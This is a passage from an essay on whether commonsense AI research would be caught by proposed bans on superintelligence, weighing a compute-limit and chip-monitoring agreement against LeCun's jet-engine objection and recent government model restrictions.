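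The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Commonsense research for a robot waiter falls far outside that definition. The answer is less clear for a model that already surpasses people in mathematics and programming. If common sense is what it lacks, the project that supplies it could make the model superintelligent, even if an identical project on a weaker model would be harmless. The statement gives no way to identify that project in advance.

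A later appeal from inside the industry is narrower. Nolan (2026) reported in July, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that these workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. Commonsense research would matter to this effort only if it helped machines do AI research without people.

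### How a ban could work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 study by researchers at MIRI, set out how governments could enforce a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model:

- Developers could train freely with fewer than 10²² operations.
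- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train at all.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The halt might last for decades.

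Inspectors can count chips, but not the ideas that reduce how many chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only about 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would hardly need permission. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, including work on better algorithms and on anything that would make cheating harder to detect. They call this a regrettable necessity and want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible.

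Whether those restrictions would cover commonsense research depends on the kind of research. Cyc involved no large training run, so the computing limits would not apply to it. The research restrictions would start with machine learning, but the coalition could extend them to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Specific uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt, which would protect the work best justified on safety grounds. A general world model would probably not be exempt. The proposal does not settle whether writing a benchmark counts as helping to develop more capable AI.

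Limits on computing would miss much of the work on improving models that already exist. Ren and colleagues estimate training computation at six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. If each of Delphi's 1.7 million training examples had about 30 tokens, training an 11-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take

6 × 11,000,000,000 × 51,000,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

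or about a three-thousandth of the lower limit. The short prompt that took Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a perfect score on the car wash question involved no training at all. If common sense is the last missing ingredient, somebody might add it without doing anything that an inspector of chips would notice.

To enforce a rule against an idea, governments would instead have to monitor the people able to work on it. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to restrict, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. They point to existing restrictions on research into nuclear and chemical weapons. That research involves recognisable materials and products, whereas commonsense research looks much like ordinary work on language, robots or child psychology. Officials could more easily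 enforce a rule about how people use an idea, such as adding new planning methods to the most capable general models, than a rule against studying common sense.

### The case against a ban

LeCun has compared such restrictions to banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody had built one yet, so officials could not have known which designs were dangerous or how engineers would make them safe. A ban would have delayed cheap air travel without preventing any crashes. On this view, people learn to make a technology safe by building it, so stopping the research would also stop them from learning how.

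Opponents can add that the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues may itself be dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that it would mean giving up useful abilities, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company succeeds, between one and ten people could control a superintelligence. This reply has some force, but only for someone who already expects superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts this would see the agreement as decades of surveillance to prevent something that was not going to happen.

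Recent events give some support to the worry about arbitrary power. Nolan reported that the US government had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing the most advanced models, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. These events show that a government can stop a particular model quickly, but may do so without explaining its standards.

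Another objection, which applies especially to common sense, is that the proposed agreement would let people keep using today's models, including ones that misjudge everyday situations, while restricting research that might correct them. Limiting what a machine can reach would make up for this with many software agents, but often not with household robots.

LeCun's comparison is a good argument against banning all commonsense research, since most of it is as far from superintelligence as the engines of 1920 were from an airliner. The comparison is less persuasive against limits on the most capable systems. Those systems could help design their successors, which jet engines never did. Engineers could also study the wreckage after a crash, but a superintelligence's failure might leave no one alive to learn from it. Officials in 1920 would have had to forbid research on a machine that did not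 yet exist, whereas officials in 2026 can inspect the models, count the chips and ask the developers what they plan to add next.
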